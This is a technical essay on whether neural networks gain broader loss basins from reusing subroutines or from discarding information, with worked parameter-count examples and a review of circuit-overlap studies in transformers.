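Suppose a network adds pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, which are prices on some inputs and game scores on others. With 100 pairs and two tasks, there are 200 inputs. The network carries a "price" or "score" label alongside the numbers because the answer has to be in dollars or points. An adder computes $w_1a+w_2b$ and has two parameters. If we treat the routing as fixed, two separate adders constrain four parameters, while a shared adder constrains two and leaves the other two unused. With numbers up to 99, there are 20,000 inputs, but the shared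 adder still constrains only two parameters.

Neither design merges inputs on the way to the adder, so Hebbar's argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Addition does lose information, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5, but it is the last step here, so there are no later parameters to free. The shared adder is therefore another answer to Hebbar's request for a mechanism that lowers the rank of $G$ without information loss.

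Merging alone could not get the count this low. A network that fits perfectly cannot merge inputs with different correct answers, and sums of numbers up to 99 have 199 different answers, so $P$ would be at least 199 at any layer. (Information loss in the looser sense, where activations occupy fewer dimensions, can do better, because all 199 sums can lie on one line.)

Another network calculates postage for parcels that weigh a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 50. It first sorts them into light, medium and heavy. Each class produces its own pattern of 50 activations, which a layer of 50 weights turns into a price. All 50 weights can affect every price, so none is unused, but they only have to satisfy three equations, one for each class. That leaves 47 free directions. If the sorting uses sharp cut-offs, these can also move within limits. For example, a cut-off between 5 and 6 kilograms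 can sit anywhere between those two weights without changing any price.

The three prices share little computation. Adjusting the 50 weights can change the price of heavy parcels without changing the other two, whereas changing $w_1$ in the adder makes the network get every sum wrong whose first number isn't zero.

The last network adds two lengths, given in metres, centimetres or millimetres. It multiplies each length by the conversion factor for its unit and passes the results to a single adder. If 100 pairs of lengths each appear in all three units, the adder receives only 100 distinct patterns from 300 inputs. The network therefore reuses a subroutine, because all three units share the adder, and also loses information, because the adder's input no longer shows which unit was used.

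With separate adders, the network would have to learn two coefficients for each unit, or six in total. The shared design has three conversion factors and two adder weights, but one direction is free because doubling all the factors and halving both weights leaves the output unchanged, so it constrains only four parameters. Merging the inputs contributes nothing to this saving, since a limit of 100 patterns doesn't restrict an adder with two weights. If the network stored the original unit alongside the converted number, the 300 inputs would stay distinct, and the adder would still serve all of them as long as it ignored the unit.

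The merging would matter if the shared step were large. If it had 1,000 weights, 300 distinct inputs could constrain up to 300 of them, while 100 merged patterns could constrain at most 100.

| Network | Training inputs | Distinct patterns at the last step, $P$ | Working parameters there, $D$ | Most it can constrain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and scores, one adder | 200 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
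| Postage table | 50 | 3 | 50 | 3 |
| Three units, one adder | 300 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Three units, shared step of 1,000 weights | 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

### When special-purpose rules drop more than a general method

The two arguments can also point to different networks. A general method often needs details of the input that a set of narrow rules can do without. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, a general solver needs the positions of the walls, while a memorised list of turns needs only the number of steps taken so far.

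Suppose a network has to give the weekday of a holiday from its name and its date, written as eight digits. The training data cover Thanksgiving, Labor Day, Good Friday and Easter Sunday over 50 years, giving 200 inputs. One solution is a calendar calculation that works for any date. Say it has 30 parameters and the training dates are varied enough to determine them all. Another is a list of four rules, such as "Thanksgiving is a Thursday", that ignore the date.

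The list merges 200 inputs into four patterns in its first layer, so it needs four constrained parameters for the answers. Ignoring the date adds at most eight more, because the weights that could bring in the eight digits have to stay at zero. The total is at most 12, compared with 30 for the calendar. After 200 examples, a Bayesian learner would favour the list by about $5\times10^{20}$ to one, ignoring constants.

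Applied to the same data, the reuse argument favours one calendar shared by all four holidays over four separate calendars with 120 parameters in total. That is correct as a comparison between one copy and several copies of the same computation, but it leaves out the possibility that a different, cruder computation fits the training data with fewer parameters than the single copy.

More varied data can reverse the result. Each further holiday with a fixed weekday adds one entry to the list, so the two solutions tie at 22 holidays. Christmas makes a bigger difference because its weekday changes from year to year. The list would need up to 50 new entries for 50 Christmases, while the calendar needs none. The list could instead group the years by weekday and store only seven answers, but grouping them would require much of the same calculation as the calendar.

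So information loss favours narrow rules when a few coarse features of the training inputs are enough to determine the answers. The difference between the two solutions also matters most in this case, because the list can't give the weekday of 4 July 2031. The calendar discards information too, since it can ignore the holiday's name, which is the only input the list uses. We therefore can't tell whether a network has learned the general method just from knowing that it has discarded a lot of information.

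### Do modules with narrow interfaces have more freedom?

*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes a project on a related question, whether modular networks have broader basins, which a comment thread below the post discussed in July 2022. A module is a part of a network with many parameters inside but few connections to the rest. Wentworth's intuition was that there should be many ways to change the inside of a module without changing what passes through its narrow interface. These changes don't affect performance, so a modular network should have many free directions. Wentworth offered this intuition as a guide for research that could be useful even if the intuition turned out to be wrong.

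Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that one could call the whole network a single module and have just as much reason to expect many ways of changing its inside while keeping its outputs the same. Wentworth agreed, and for the same reason was "not entirely convinced" by the argument either. Another commenter, adamShimi, defended the argument by saying that a network needs more than one module to count as modular. But that only settles the definition of "modular", and showing that modularity broadens basins still requires comparing a modular network with an undivided one.

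Bushnaq identified a missing step in johnswentworth's argument, which would have to show that two modules with $n/2$ parameters each have more freedom than one network with $n$. At first sight they have less, because the modular network has to behave in a particular way at two places instead of one. A reader asked whether more constraints would mean a narrower basin, and Bushnaq replied that this was the point, since the argument seemed to show the opposite of what it was meant to show.

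If the earlier network, with 100 parameters, 20 training inputs and 80 free directions, is divided into two halves of 50 parameters, the first half might pass a single number to the second. If that number has to stay the same on every input, each half must satisfy 20 equations, which leaves 30 free directions in each half, or 60 in total. The network's other 20 free directions change the number and adjust the second half to compensate. The changes in Wentworth's story are therefore only some of the free directions the network already has, so counting them cannot show that modular networks have more.

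Byrnes's objection does not affect the reuse claim. Sharing one subroutine among $K$ tasks saves parameters because it makes $K-1$ copies unnecessary, however much freedom there is inside the remaining copy. A shared subroutine will often be a module, but a module that serves only one task saves no parameters through reuse.

### Bushnaq's route through dropped information

Bushnaq still expected modular networks to have broader basins, for a less direct reason. Modularity seemed connected to abstraction, abstraction to generality, and generality to breadth. The mathematics available at the time, which Bushnaq called "hand-wavy", linked breadth to dropping as much information about the input as possible while still getting the right answer. Modules drop information by passing on small summaries of what happens inside them.

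This is a difference that Wentworth's story lacked, but a narrow interface doesn't guarantee it. A single number can take 20 different values on 20 inputs, so that no inputs are merged. Even then, there can be a saving if the interface lies within a wider layer, because activations that span few dimensions leave the next layer's weights less constrained. But keeping the activations in those dimensions may constrain the earlier layers more, as in the linear network where discarding information early constrained as many parameters as discarding it late.

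More general solutions also don't always have broader basins. In the holiday example, the list of rules is the less general solution, yet it passes on the smaller summary and has the broader basin. Bushnaq's chain works better when the training data are so varied that no crude summary gives the right answers.

Later in the same thread, Bushnaq restated the mathematics in terms of the number and size of a network's orthogonal features, and described this as extending and quantifying Hebbar's notion of information loss. If features are the rows of $G$, this version also covers reuse. An idle copy contributes features of size zero. Merging leaves fewer distinct inputs on which the features can differ, so fewer features can be independent. For example, a network that receives 20 independent bits and passes on only 10 can send at most 1,024 different patterns to its later layers. If those layers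 have 10,000 parameters, at least 8,976 directions in their parameter space are flat, whether or not any subroutine is shared.

In a comment on Hebbar's post, Bushnaq had also suggested an argument based on the Hessian that would apply to networks that fit imperfectly. The Hessian of a modular network might have only weak or low-dimensional links between the parameters of different modules, which Bushnaq thought would make its eigenvalues less extreme. But less extreme eigenvalues don't always mean a broader basin. Suppose two parameters, one in each module, both have a curvature of 1 when varied alone. If they don't interact, both eigenvalues are 1. If the mixed second derivative is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the area of the basin is about 2.3 times as large, because the widening in the flat direction outweighs the narrowing in the steep one.

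The same holds for any number of parameters. If the individual curvatures stay fixed, the determinant of the Hessian is largest when the mixed terms are all zero, by Hadamard's inequality. To second order, weak interaction between modules therefore makes the basin smaller unless something else compensates, such as lower curvature along the individual parameters or additional free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues' later case for modular networks relies on additional free directions. They call it "a heuristic argument" and base a method for finding modules on it.

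## Which assumptions must hold for reuse to save parameters?

Ideally, sharing one copy of a subroutine among $K$ tasks divides the effective parameter count by $K$. Real networks can save less than this because the tasks may need slightly different computations, and bringing their inputs to a shared subroutine can take extra parameters. The parameters in the leftover copies may not be completely free to vary, and some architectures cannot use one copy everywhere it is needed. Sharing also links tasks that could otherwise vary independently.

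### The shared solution has to fit as well

Suppose a network adds pairs of scores and also adds pairs of prices with a 20% tax. Two separate adders fit both tasks exactly with four parameters, using weights of 1 for scores and 1.2 for prices. A shared adder has two parameters, and the best compromise is to set both to 1.1. If each pair sums to about 1 before tax, every answer is off by about 0.1, which gives an average squared error of about 0.01.

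For a Bayesian learner, saving $m$ effective parameters multiplies a solution's odds by $n^{m/2}$, while a loss that is higher by $\Delta L$ multiplies them by $e^{-n\Delta L}$. Ignoring constants, sharing has the better odds only while

$$\frac{m}{2}\ln n > n\,\Delta L.$$

Here $m=2$ and $\Delta L=0.01$. After 100 examples, the learner favours the shared adder by about 37 to one. The odds are even at about 650 examples, and after 2,000 the learner favours separate adders by about 240,000 to one. The benefit of having fewer parameters grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, but the penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to the amount of data, so with enough data even a small difference in loss outweighs the benefit of having fewer parameters.

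Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times. In language modelling, this can perform much worse than using the same number of layers with separate weights. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), an ordinary six-layer model had a loss 0.161 nats lower than an ordinary three-layer model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Running a three-layer block twice closed only 35% of this gap, and running a six-layer block twice closed 24% of the gap between six and twelve layers.

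In the smaller pair, the looped model was still 0.104 nats per token worse than the ordinary six-layer model. By the inequality above, sharing would have to save about 10 million effective parameters to make up for that after a billion tokens. But looping forces whole layers to be identical, whether or not they should do the same thing, and the gap might be much smaller for a network that shared only a well-chosen subroutine.

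### Interfaces have to be cheap

The network with the taxed prices can avoid the compromise by adding one parameter. It uses the same adder for scores and prices, then multiplies the price total by 1.2. This fits both tasks exactly with three parameters instead of four. The multiplier is an interface parameter, which converts a task's inputs into the form a shared subroutine accepts or converts the subroutine's output into the form the task needs.

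If a subroutine has $d$ parameters and each of $K$ tasks needs $r$ interface parameters, the shared design constrains $d+Kr$ parameters and the separate design constrains $Kd$. Sharing saves parameters when

$$r < d\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

The table shows how quickly interfaces can use up the saving for a subroutine with 1,000 parameters. Ten separate copies would constrain 10,000.

| Interface parameters per task | Shared count for ten tasks | Fewest tasks for which sharing saves parameters |
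|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 3 |
| 900 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | none |

Sharing a subroutine between two tasks saves parameters only if each interface is less than half the size of the subroutine, though with many tasks the interface only has to be smaller than the subroutine. Sharing a small subroutine is therefore unlikely to save parameters unless the tasks' inputs already have the same form. For example, picking out two numbers from a layer of 100 units can take 200 weights, while the adder that would use them has only two.

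However, a separate copy also needs input and output layers. If the interface only replaces those layers, they already account for $r$ of the copy's $d$ parameters. Sharing across $K$ tasks then takes $d+(K-1)r$ parameters, which is never more than the $Kd$ needed for separate copies. With $d=1{,}000$, $r=900$ and ten tasks, the total is 9,100 instead of 10,000. Sharing can therefore use more parameters than separate copies only if the interface does conversion work that separate copies would not need.

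### Idle parameters have to be free

If a leftover copy still receives inputs and connects to the output, it must contribute nothing to it. The number of parameters this constrains depends on the type of unit.

If a linear unit has ten incoming and ten outgoing weights, setting the outgoing weights to zero removes its effect on the network's output, so the incoming weights can take any value. But the outgoing weights must stay at zero, so half of the unit's parameters are still constrained.

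Ten spare linear units between ten inputs and ten outputs have 200 parameters. Setting all their outgoing weights to zero removes their effect on the output, but constrains 100 of those parameters. Only 75 conditions are needed if the incoming weights pass on just five independent combinations of the inputs, which takes 25 conditions, and the outgoing weights cancel those five, which takes 50. The linear-network formula gives 75 as the minimum, provided nothing else in the network can compensate for what these units add.

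This greatly reduces the benefit of sharing. Suppose ten tasks each have a copy of this kind, and all ten need the same full-rank map. A working copy constrains 100 parameters, so ten constrain 1,000. If one copy serves all the tasks but the other nine still receive their own tasks' inputs, each of those nine constrains 75 parameters, and the total is $100+9\times75=775$. Sharing then saves less than a quarter of the parameters, instead of the nine tenths it would save if the unused copies constrained none.

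An idle ReLU unit adds nothing to the effective parameter count if it stays well below its threshold on all the training data, because none of its parameters then needs an exact value.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) prove a general version of this in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*. They consider a Bayesian learner that uses a large ReLU network to model data generated by a smaller one. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the coefficient of the learner's $\log n$ penalty is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network, regardless of how many spare units and layers the learner has. Spare layers do not raise this bound because a ReLU layer with positive weights transforms nonnegative activations linearly, and the last layer can undo the transformation.

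For example, a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 121 parameters, including biases. With 1,000 hidden units it would have 12,001, but the bound on the effective count would still be 121. The bound is weaker if the inputs are unbounded in every direction. A first-layer unit with nonzero incoming weights then fires on some inputs whatever its bias, so the proof sets the spare units' outgoing weights to zero. With 990 spare units and one output, this adds 990 to the bound, raising it to 1,111.

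Keeping a ReLU unit idle reduces the available volume of parameter settings, even when its inputs are bounded. Suppose a unit has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and its weights and bias range from −1 to 1. Only about 1% of settings keep it off for every possible input, which reduces the log volume by about 6.6 bits. Constraining one parameter at a tolerance of 0.0001 gives the same reduction, but the reduction from idleness does not grow as the tolerance falls.

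If the inputs range from −1 to 1, only about one setting in 80 million keeps the unit off, so keeping it off takes 26 bits. For a unit with a single outgoing weight, holding that weight at zero would then take fewer bits at this tolerance. A working unit with ten outgoing weights takes about 133 bits by the same calculation, so making it idle still saves most of those bits.

### One copy has to serve every use

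The ideal count also assumes that each task uses the subroutine only once per input. An ordinary feedforward network applies the same weights to every input, and a transformer also applies them at every position in a text. But within one pass, information goes through each layer only once, so if the output of a subroutine has to go back into the same subroutine, the network needs a second copy in a later layer.

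Questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" need this kind of repetition, because the network has to look up Bob's mother and then her boss. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares three ways of answering them. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 people with 17 relations each, leaving out the storage needed for names. The last column is based on the assumption that a transformer stores about two bits per parameter, as earlier experiments suggested.

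| Method | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup, used twice | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| Two copies of the lookup | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| A separate answer for every two-step question | 2,880,000 | 1,440,000 |

Researchers trained transformers with up to 15 million parameters on facts about fictional people and estimated how much information the models had stored. The estimates best matched two copies of the lookup, one for each step of a two-step question. The models' mistakes also suggested two copies. Although the training data included every fact as a one-step question, the models could use a fact as the second step only if it had appeared in that position during training. If both steps had shared one lookup, learning the fact once would have been enough.

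The storage estimates are less conclusive than the mistakes because they assume two bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter in their own runs on one-step questions. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations also failed to identify the intermediate person in each question.

A model can avoid the second copy by using chain of thought, which means writing out its intermediate answer. The text "Bob's mother is Alice" becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the same lookup can process it. With chain of thought, the storage estimates approached the figure for a single lookup. Performance on unfamiliar combinations also improved, but not consistently.

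Looping is another way to use one copy several times. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow links around a ring of 16 nodes, given the links in shuffled order. A four-layer block run eight times, with 3.2 million parameters, solved the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer transformer, with 25.7 million parameters, solved it in four of five runs at a lower learning rate than the one they first used. The looped model also succeeded in all five runs at that lower rate. Every step of this task is the same, so sharing did not reduce accuracy.

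The ordinary model did not seem to contain a row of copies that each followed one link. On questions with four steps, classifiers could read each node from the looped model's activations a few layers after the previous one. In the ordinary model, all four nodes became readable only between layers 26 and 30. The classifiers were linear and could have missed nodes that the model stored in another form. But if the ordinary model did use a different method, comparing eight copies with one does not describe the alternatives available during training. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows theoretically that a looped model can simulate an ordinary model with few distinct layers while being only slightly larger than it.

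Storing a single copy of a fact does not always let a model reuse it in new combinations. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained looped four-layer transformers on 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-step combinations, or nearly seven combinations per fact, and kept 5% of the facts out of the combinations. Weight sharing let the models combine the facts they had seen only on their own, which ordinary transformers struggle to do. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), which used a different training objective, a looped model failed to combine such facts when the data contained only two or four combinations per fact.

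In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer answered many two-step questions wrongly, even though it had found the intermediate person by the end of the first loop and could recall any fact within a single loop. The lookup may have failed in the second loop because it received that person as an internal activation pattern, whereas in one-step questions the name arrives as an ordinary input.

Separate copies can fail in a similar way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that forced a model to store the first of two synthetic facts in earlier layers than the second. The model still could not connect the facts without writing out the intermediate answer.

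### The architecture determines which functions are cheap

In some architectures, a function with a very short program takes up very little of parameter space. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives an example simple enough to analyse in detail. The network has two layers, binary inputs, and first-layer weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit fires when the inputs match a combination such as "the first input is on and the third is off", and the output is on if any unit fires (or, in some settings, if none does).

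Each network of this kind matches a formula in disjunctive normal form, a list of AND conditions joined by OR. Mingard measures a function's complexity by the number of individual conditions in its shortest formula. The prior over weights gives functions with short formulas exponentially more volume.

This architecture cannot store an intermediate result and use it again, so it needs a very large number of conditions to compute parity. The parity of $k$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are on. A short program can compute it by flipping a running answer each time it reads a 1, and hardly gets longer as $k$ grows. The shortest disjunctive normal form has $k2^{k-1}$ conditions, which is 448 for seven bits. A chain of six two-bit parities needs only 24 conditions, and a loop that reuses a single two-bit parity needs four, plus whatever it takes to feed in the next bit.

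Mingard finds that parity functions are even rarer in the prior than their formula lengths would suggest. In experiments with seven input bits and no weight decay, a sampler that approximates a Bayesian learner never did better than chance on the parity of six or seven bits, however much of the training data it received. So a learner can be strongly biased toward simple functions and still fail to learn one with a very short program. Mingard's model covers only discrete weights and bits, and ordinary networks may be biased toward different functions.

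Solomonoff induction is an idealized form of Bayesian learning that gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. But any method of prediction can be said to favour short descriptions in some language, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out. We therefore learn little from the claim that neural networks have a simplicity bias until we know which language their architecture corresponds to.

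Bushnaq's error bound applies to any architecture, but its size depends on $C(\epsilon)$, the number of bits that architecture needs to specify a function to within $\epsilon$ bits of error per example. Over $n$ examples, the learner's total error exceeds a reference network's by at most $C(\epsilon)+n\epsilon$, for whichever tolerance $\epsilon$ makes this sum smallest. Suppose an adder has 10 parameters and each takes $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits to specify. With 1,000 examples, the best tolerance is about 0.014, and the excess error is at most 76 bits. Two separate adders have 20 parameters in total, which raises the maximum excess to 131 bits.

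Bushnaq leaves open whether these costs resemble the lengths of computer programs. The volume argument relies on the unproved conjecture that a network can predict about as well as any short program. Bushnaq expects something like the converse, that a universal computer with enough time and memory can predict about as well as any neural network, with an added cost for describing the architecture.

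An attempt to prove that transformers with chain of thought can match short programs failed because of unused parameters. Bushnaq tried storing a program in ReLU units, one for each bit. A short program leaves some units unused. Very negative biases can keep these units off, but only if their incoming weights are small enough not to overcome the biases. Unless unused parameters can take any value, the bound multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1.

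Musat's theorem about looped networks avoids this problem because an idle weight can be zero, which adds nothing to the total weight. The theorem holds for any standard measure of total weight, but it does not cover volume, so the problem remains for the reuse argument.

### Sharing must not link the tasks too tightly

Bushnaq and colleagues' argument for modular networks seems to count against sharing. They consider two parallel modules with different inputs and outputs. If the modules do not interact, moving along a free direction in one never changes which directions are free in the other. With the connections between the modules held at zero, the network's free directions are those of the two modules combined.

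If one module passes numbers to the other, a change in the first can affect the second. The only directions in the first module that are sure to stay free are those that leave all these numbers unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate the cost by assuming that each number would remove the same amount of freedom if its connection had a weight of 1. A weaker connection of weight $w$ removes a fraction

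$$1-2\,\frac{\log w}{\log\epsilon}$$

of that amount. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a connection of weight 0.1 removes half as much freedom as one of weight 1, and a connection of weight 0.01 or less removes none. Two connections of weight 0.1 therefore cost as much as one of weight 1, provided their effects are independent.

Sharing a subroutine connects tasks that separate copies would keep isolated. This can offset part of the saving in parameters, as in the network that adds lengths in metres, centimetres and millimetres. Sharing the adder removes four weights but lowers the number of constrained parameters by only two, from six to four. With separate adders, the conversion factor and adder for each unit can be rescaled independently, whereas a shared adder forces all three units to use the same scale. This removes two of the three free rescalings, which cancels half of the saving.

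Sharing a subroutine saves a larger fraction of its first layer's parameters when that layer is wide relative to its input. Suppose a linear interface passes $m$ numbers to a subroutine whose first layer has $h$ units, with $h$ at least $m$. A separate copy of that layer has $mh$ weights, but the layer can undo any invertible linear mixing of the numbers by the interface, so $m^2$ of these parameters are redundant. Sharing the layer therefore saves $m(h-m)$ effective parameters for each copy it replaces. With $m=10$ and $h=100$, this is 900 of the 1,000 weights. With $m=h=10$, the saving is zero because each task's interface could have done that layer's work itself.

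Johnston and colleagues describe a similar freedom in their two-step lookups. Two separate copies can use any private code for the person in the middle, as long as the second copy reads the code the first one writes. For 1,000 people, this freedom is worth about 10,000 of the 339,000 bits. Johnston and colleagues doubt their models could use it, since the models may also have to use the same stored facts to answer one-step questions.

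Individual units in real networks often respond to several unrelated features, so a redundant copy of a subroutine may have few parameters of its own to free.

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that modular networks have fewer effective parameters if all else is equal. Their calculation holds the connections between modules fixed, so it misses any free directions that changing those connections could open up. They add that non-modular solutions might be far more common, or that real networks might have no modular solutions with low loss. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have fewer effective parameters, but reuse could be one. Sharing a subroutine makes two tasks less separate, but it can also free most of the parameters in a second copy of the subroutine. In the lengths network, sharing saves twice as many effective parameters as the coupling adds.

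## Do trained networks reuse subroutines, and do broader basins go with reuse or information loss?

No programmer writes the subroutines of a trained network, so researchers have to search for them. They usually run the network on many examples of one task while switching off or replacing parts of it. The parts whose removal or replacement damages the answers most make up the task's circuit. If two tasks have largely the same circuit, the network may be using one subroutine for both.

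### Two tasks with mostly the same attention heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it must name Matthew as the recipient. In the colours task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared 25 attention heads. Four more heads belonged only to the names circuit and three only to the colours circuit, so the overlap was 25 out of 32, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

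Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word and end with "mover" heads that copy a word from the text into the answer. In between, the names task uses "inhibition" heads to steer the movers away from the repeated name, while the colours task uses other heads to steer them towards the object in the question.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colours task right. Its inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they gave a noisy signal that did not favour the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit acted as it does in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the names circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap, because it shows the mover heads responding to the same kind of signal in the same way on both tasks. But it covers only two tasks, chosen because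 the researchers expected them to need similar processes.

### Unrelated tasks overlap too

High overlap between two tasks' circuits means little if every pair of tasks has it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a colour-copying question, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and every MLP block (a layer of neurons that follows the attention heads) and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then repeated the procedure with single neurons from the MLP blocks.

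The table gives two figures in most cells because Li and Subramani scored the parts with two different methods.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of one example's circuit that lies in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses from switching off its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

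At the level of heads and blocks, switching off one task's circuit hurt a second, unrelated task about as much as switching off the second task's own circuit. Under the first scoring method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit). At the level of neurons, overlap was near zero for almost every pair except the two sets of science questions, and switching off a circuit mostly hurt only its own task. The exception was the names task, whose accuracy did not change when its own neuron circuit was switched off.

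Some of the overlap at the coarser level follows from arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, 26 of them MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains about 23 parts. Under the first scoring method, more than 93% of the parts in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. Such a circuit contains about 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 22 must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are.

Li and Subramani therefore object that the 78% overlap Merullo and colleagues found may reflect parts that every task needs rather than a common algorithm. The objection seems weaker for attention heads than for MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, but only three of them were heads, and Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. They also noted that the circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small has essentially no overlap with the names circuit. Their repair of the colours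 task does not depend on the overlap figure.

The two scoring methods also found different circuits for the same task. These circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, which is less than the overlap the first method found between different tasks. So whether two tasks appear to "share a circuit" depends heavily on the method used to find the circuits.

### Why sharing a layer is weaker than sharing a subroutine

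The reuse claim holds only if the same parameters do the same computation for several tasks. Suppose the network that adds up both prices and scores has two separate adders in one layer. Switching off that layer ruins both tasks, so the layer belongs to both circuits even though the adders share no parameters.

Two tasks can use the same layer of a language model without sharing any neurons. Each MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B, for example, contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could each rely on 100 of them with no overlap. Even a shared neuron does not guarantee a shared subroutine, since the two tasks may use it for unrelated features.

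Low overlap between neurons is not good evidence against reuse either. Addition and science questions may have no subroutine that both could use, and then the reuse claim doesn't imply any overlap. The neuron circuits were also unstable within each task. Only about 4% of a typical example's neurons were in the task's circuit, so the comparison left out most of what the model did on that example. Li and Subramani also tried sparse features, which are learned combinations of neurons, in Gemma 2 2B and got much the same result.

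Addition gave the clearest sign of components dedicated to a single task. When Li and Subramani switched off only the heads and blocks that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For most other tasks, switching off the parts exclusive to a circuit hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task.

### Tasks that need the same computation

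A fairer test uses tasks that plainly call for a common step. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" returns the whole string twice and "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols. To find the circuit for each operation, they learned a mask that kept as few neuron outputs as possible and fixed the rest at their average values, while preserving the model's predictions. The method recovered every neuron correctly on small transformers they had compiled from known programs.

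They then tested each circuit on the other operations. The table shows the fraction of strings each circuit got exactly right.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Echo | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Repeat | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Swap | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Although repeating a string amounts to copying it twice, the copy circuit cannot do it. The repeat circuit can do both tasks. We would expect this if the repeat circuit contained the copying neurons plus others that start a second pass. The model outputs one symbol at a time, so the same neurons could do the copying on both passes.

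These results also partly answer Li and Subramani's objection. If any circuit with enough general-purpose parts could copy, the circuit for reversing a string should be able to copy too, but it copied no strings correctly. The accuracies cannot rule out a second set of copying neurons inside the repeat circuit. Checking for one requires measuring the overlap between the circuits, and Mondorf and colleagues report notable overlap between circuits with similar functions. They also combined circuits, for example by taking all the neurons that belong to either one, to perform operations that neither circuit could perform alone.

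The results for ordinary addition are less clear. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sorted two-number addition problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. For each group, Sun scored more than 79,000 connections inside Gemma 2 2B by how much removing each one changed the model's performance, then compared the connections' rankings between groups.

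The 64 groups formed about five families when the threshold for "the same circuit" was a correlation of 0.6. One family contained sums of equally long numbers, another sums of numbers whose lengths differed by one digit, and a third sums whose second number had a single digit. The other two were split by whether the first or the second number was longer. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family, and as the threshold approached 1, every group became its own family. The correlations therefore don't determine how many adders the model has.

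The model's errors are more informative. In some cases, accuracy changed by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first. An adder that treats its two inputs alike should be equally accurate in either order. This suggests that Gemma 2 2B has no single, fully general adder, although a general adder with faulty interfaces could make similar mistakes. Sun also found that groups within a family shared many important connections, and that some groups' circuits contained those of other groups, so partial reuse is still possible.

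### Finding parameters that matter only on some inputs

Circuits made of heads or neurons describe where the activity is, but the volume argument concerns parameters, so a method that works on parameters can test it more directly. Csordás and colleagues' *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) studied function reuse with differentiable weight masks. A mask gives each weight an adjustable value that fades it in or out, so gradient descent can search for the weights a function needs. If the masks for two functions select the same weights, the functions at least share parameters, which overlap between layers does not show.

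Individual weights can still be the wrong unit, since free directions often involve several weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, search for directions in parameter space instead. They reason that a network with many free directions over its whole training set should have even more over a part of it. In the network with separate adders, for instance, the score adder's parameters are all free when the data includes only prices.

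The method compares the network's output on each input with its output on another, randomly chosen input. It computes how a small change to each parameter would move the first output towards or away from the second, which gives one gradient per input. It then learns a set of directions in parameter space such that each gradient is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. A direction that contributes only to the gradients of certain inputs is a candidate for a subroutine that the network uses only on those inputs.

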